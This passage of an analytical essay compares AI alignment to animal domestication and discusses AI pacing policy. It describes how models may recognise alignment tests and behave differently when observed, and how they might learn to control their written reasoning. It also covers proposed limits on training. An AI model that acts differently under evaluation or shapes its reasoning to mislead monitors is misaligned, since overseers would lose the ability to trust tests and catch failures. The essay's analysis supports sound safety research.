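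In their 2026 reply in PNAS, Müller and colleagues argue that even selection under full human control can go wrong. As AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their outward behaviour ("phenotypic" evaluation). Such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures, and the pressure to make systems useful as well as controllable increases the risk.

Boudry accepts that this is probably true and carries some risk, but points out that breeders selected dogs for millennia without understanding their genes or development. That is correct, but breeders could take that risk because the worst failure of a dog hurts a few people, and its owner can then stop it. Dogs also do not change their behaviour because they recognise a temperament test. The rule of three, by which *n* clean tests rule out failure rates above about 3/*n*, assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests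 as it does elsewhere. If the agent can tell the difference, even a million clean tests may provide little evidence of what it will do outside them.

Besides observing a model's behaviour, AI developers can study its internal activity and read the reasoning it writes before it answers. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is unreasonably pessimistic about the study of network internals. Breeders had nothing like written reasoning to inspect, but a model might learn to control what it writes. *Fine-tuning experiments on CoT controllability* (2026) trained four models to follow instructions about how to write their reasoning. Their average success rate on unfamiliar tasks remained low, but a small amount of training raised it from 2.9 per cent to 8.8 per cent.

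Recent models are getting better at recognising tests. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) had AI agents investigate 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of ability. Newer models were better at telling the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap.

A model that recognises a test might still behave exactly as it would in a real environment. The findings show that models have one of the abilities they would need for strategic deception, but not that they have a motive for it.

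They also weaken a reassuring argument from Boudry, who says that developers retrain models that appear deceptive and cites evidence that models score better on alignment tests over time, which he calls "domestication working as advertised". Scores would rise whether models were becoming better aligned or better at recognising tests. To tell these apart, developers need evidence that does not depend on the model believing it is unobserved, such as measurements of its internal activity or records of its behaviour in real use.

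### How fast AI was changing in late 2026

The gain time of 3.5 months may already be out of date. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, which is about seven times as fast. With loss measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose by 2 per cent a year in the first period and 17 per cent a year in the second. The newer rate is based on less than a year of models.

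gw gives a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. If this is right, the acceleration resembles the human leap in one respect, because a bottleneck had held back improvements that then arrived together. But the backlog amounted to two years of ordinary research, nowhere near the billionfold reserve that Pope describes, and progress may slow once OpenAI has used it up.

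Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, driven by models trained to reason before they answer. Yet two broad indices of ability did not show the break that appeared in OpenAI's loss figures. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggest that models may differ in how well they use a longer output to work through a problem. This hypothesis would explain how prediction could improve abruptly while overall ability did not.

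Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. If developers cannot easily measure what a new model can do, they will probably take longer to notice what is wrong with it.

Developers have some control over how fast AI gains ability, because they decide when to train the next model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measures. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Developers would then have to get better at correcting AI before making it more capable, however fast each could otherwise advance.

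Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic but doubted pretraining loss as the measure, because it leaves out the later stage of training with rewards, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay under the limit while its models became much more capable, and the limit would encourage it to rely more on that later stage. Davis expected mistakes in the rewards to matter most in this kind of training.

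Amodei (2026), who leads Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. He writes that no safety or security incident prompted the delay. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from abilities to alignment and safety, which could shorten the correction time as well.

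A six-week delay is about 40% of a 3.5-month doubling time. That could be long enough to fix a fault developers already understand, but it adds little time for finding one they have not noticed. Amodei calls the delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The fox breeders could have skipped a season without losing much, because they had no competitors.

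The forecasters at the AI Futures Project think much longer delays are necessary. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that does not go far enough. The forecasters believe that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China. They favour pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and he believes developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei does want legislation to include a speed limit that would stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement.
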